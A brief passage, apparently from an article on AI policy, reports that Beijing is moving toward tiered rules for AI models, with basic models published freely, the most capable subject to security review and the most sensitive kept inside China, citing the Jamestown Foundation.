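Beijing's plans suggest that it doesn't regard wide use as a complete substitute for a lead. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Beijing is moving toward a system in which companies could publish basic models freely, the most capable models would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay inside China.
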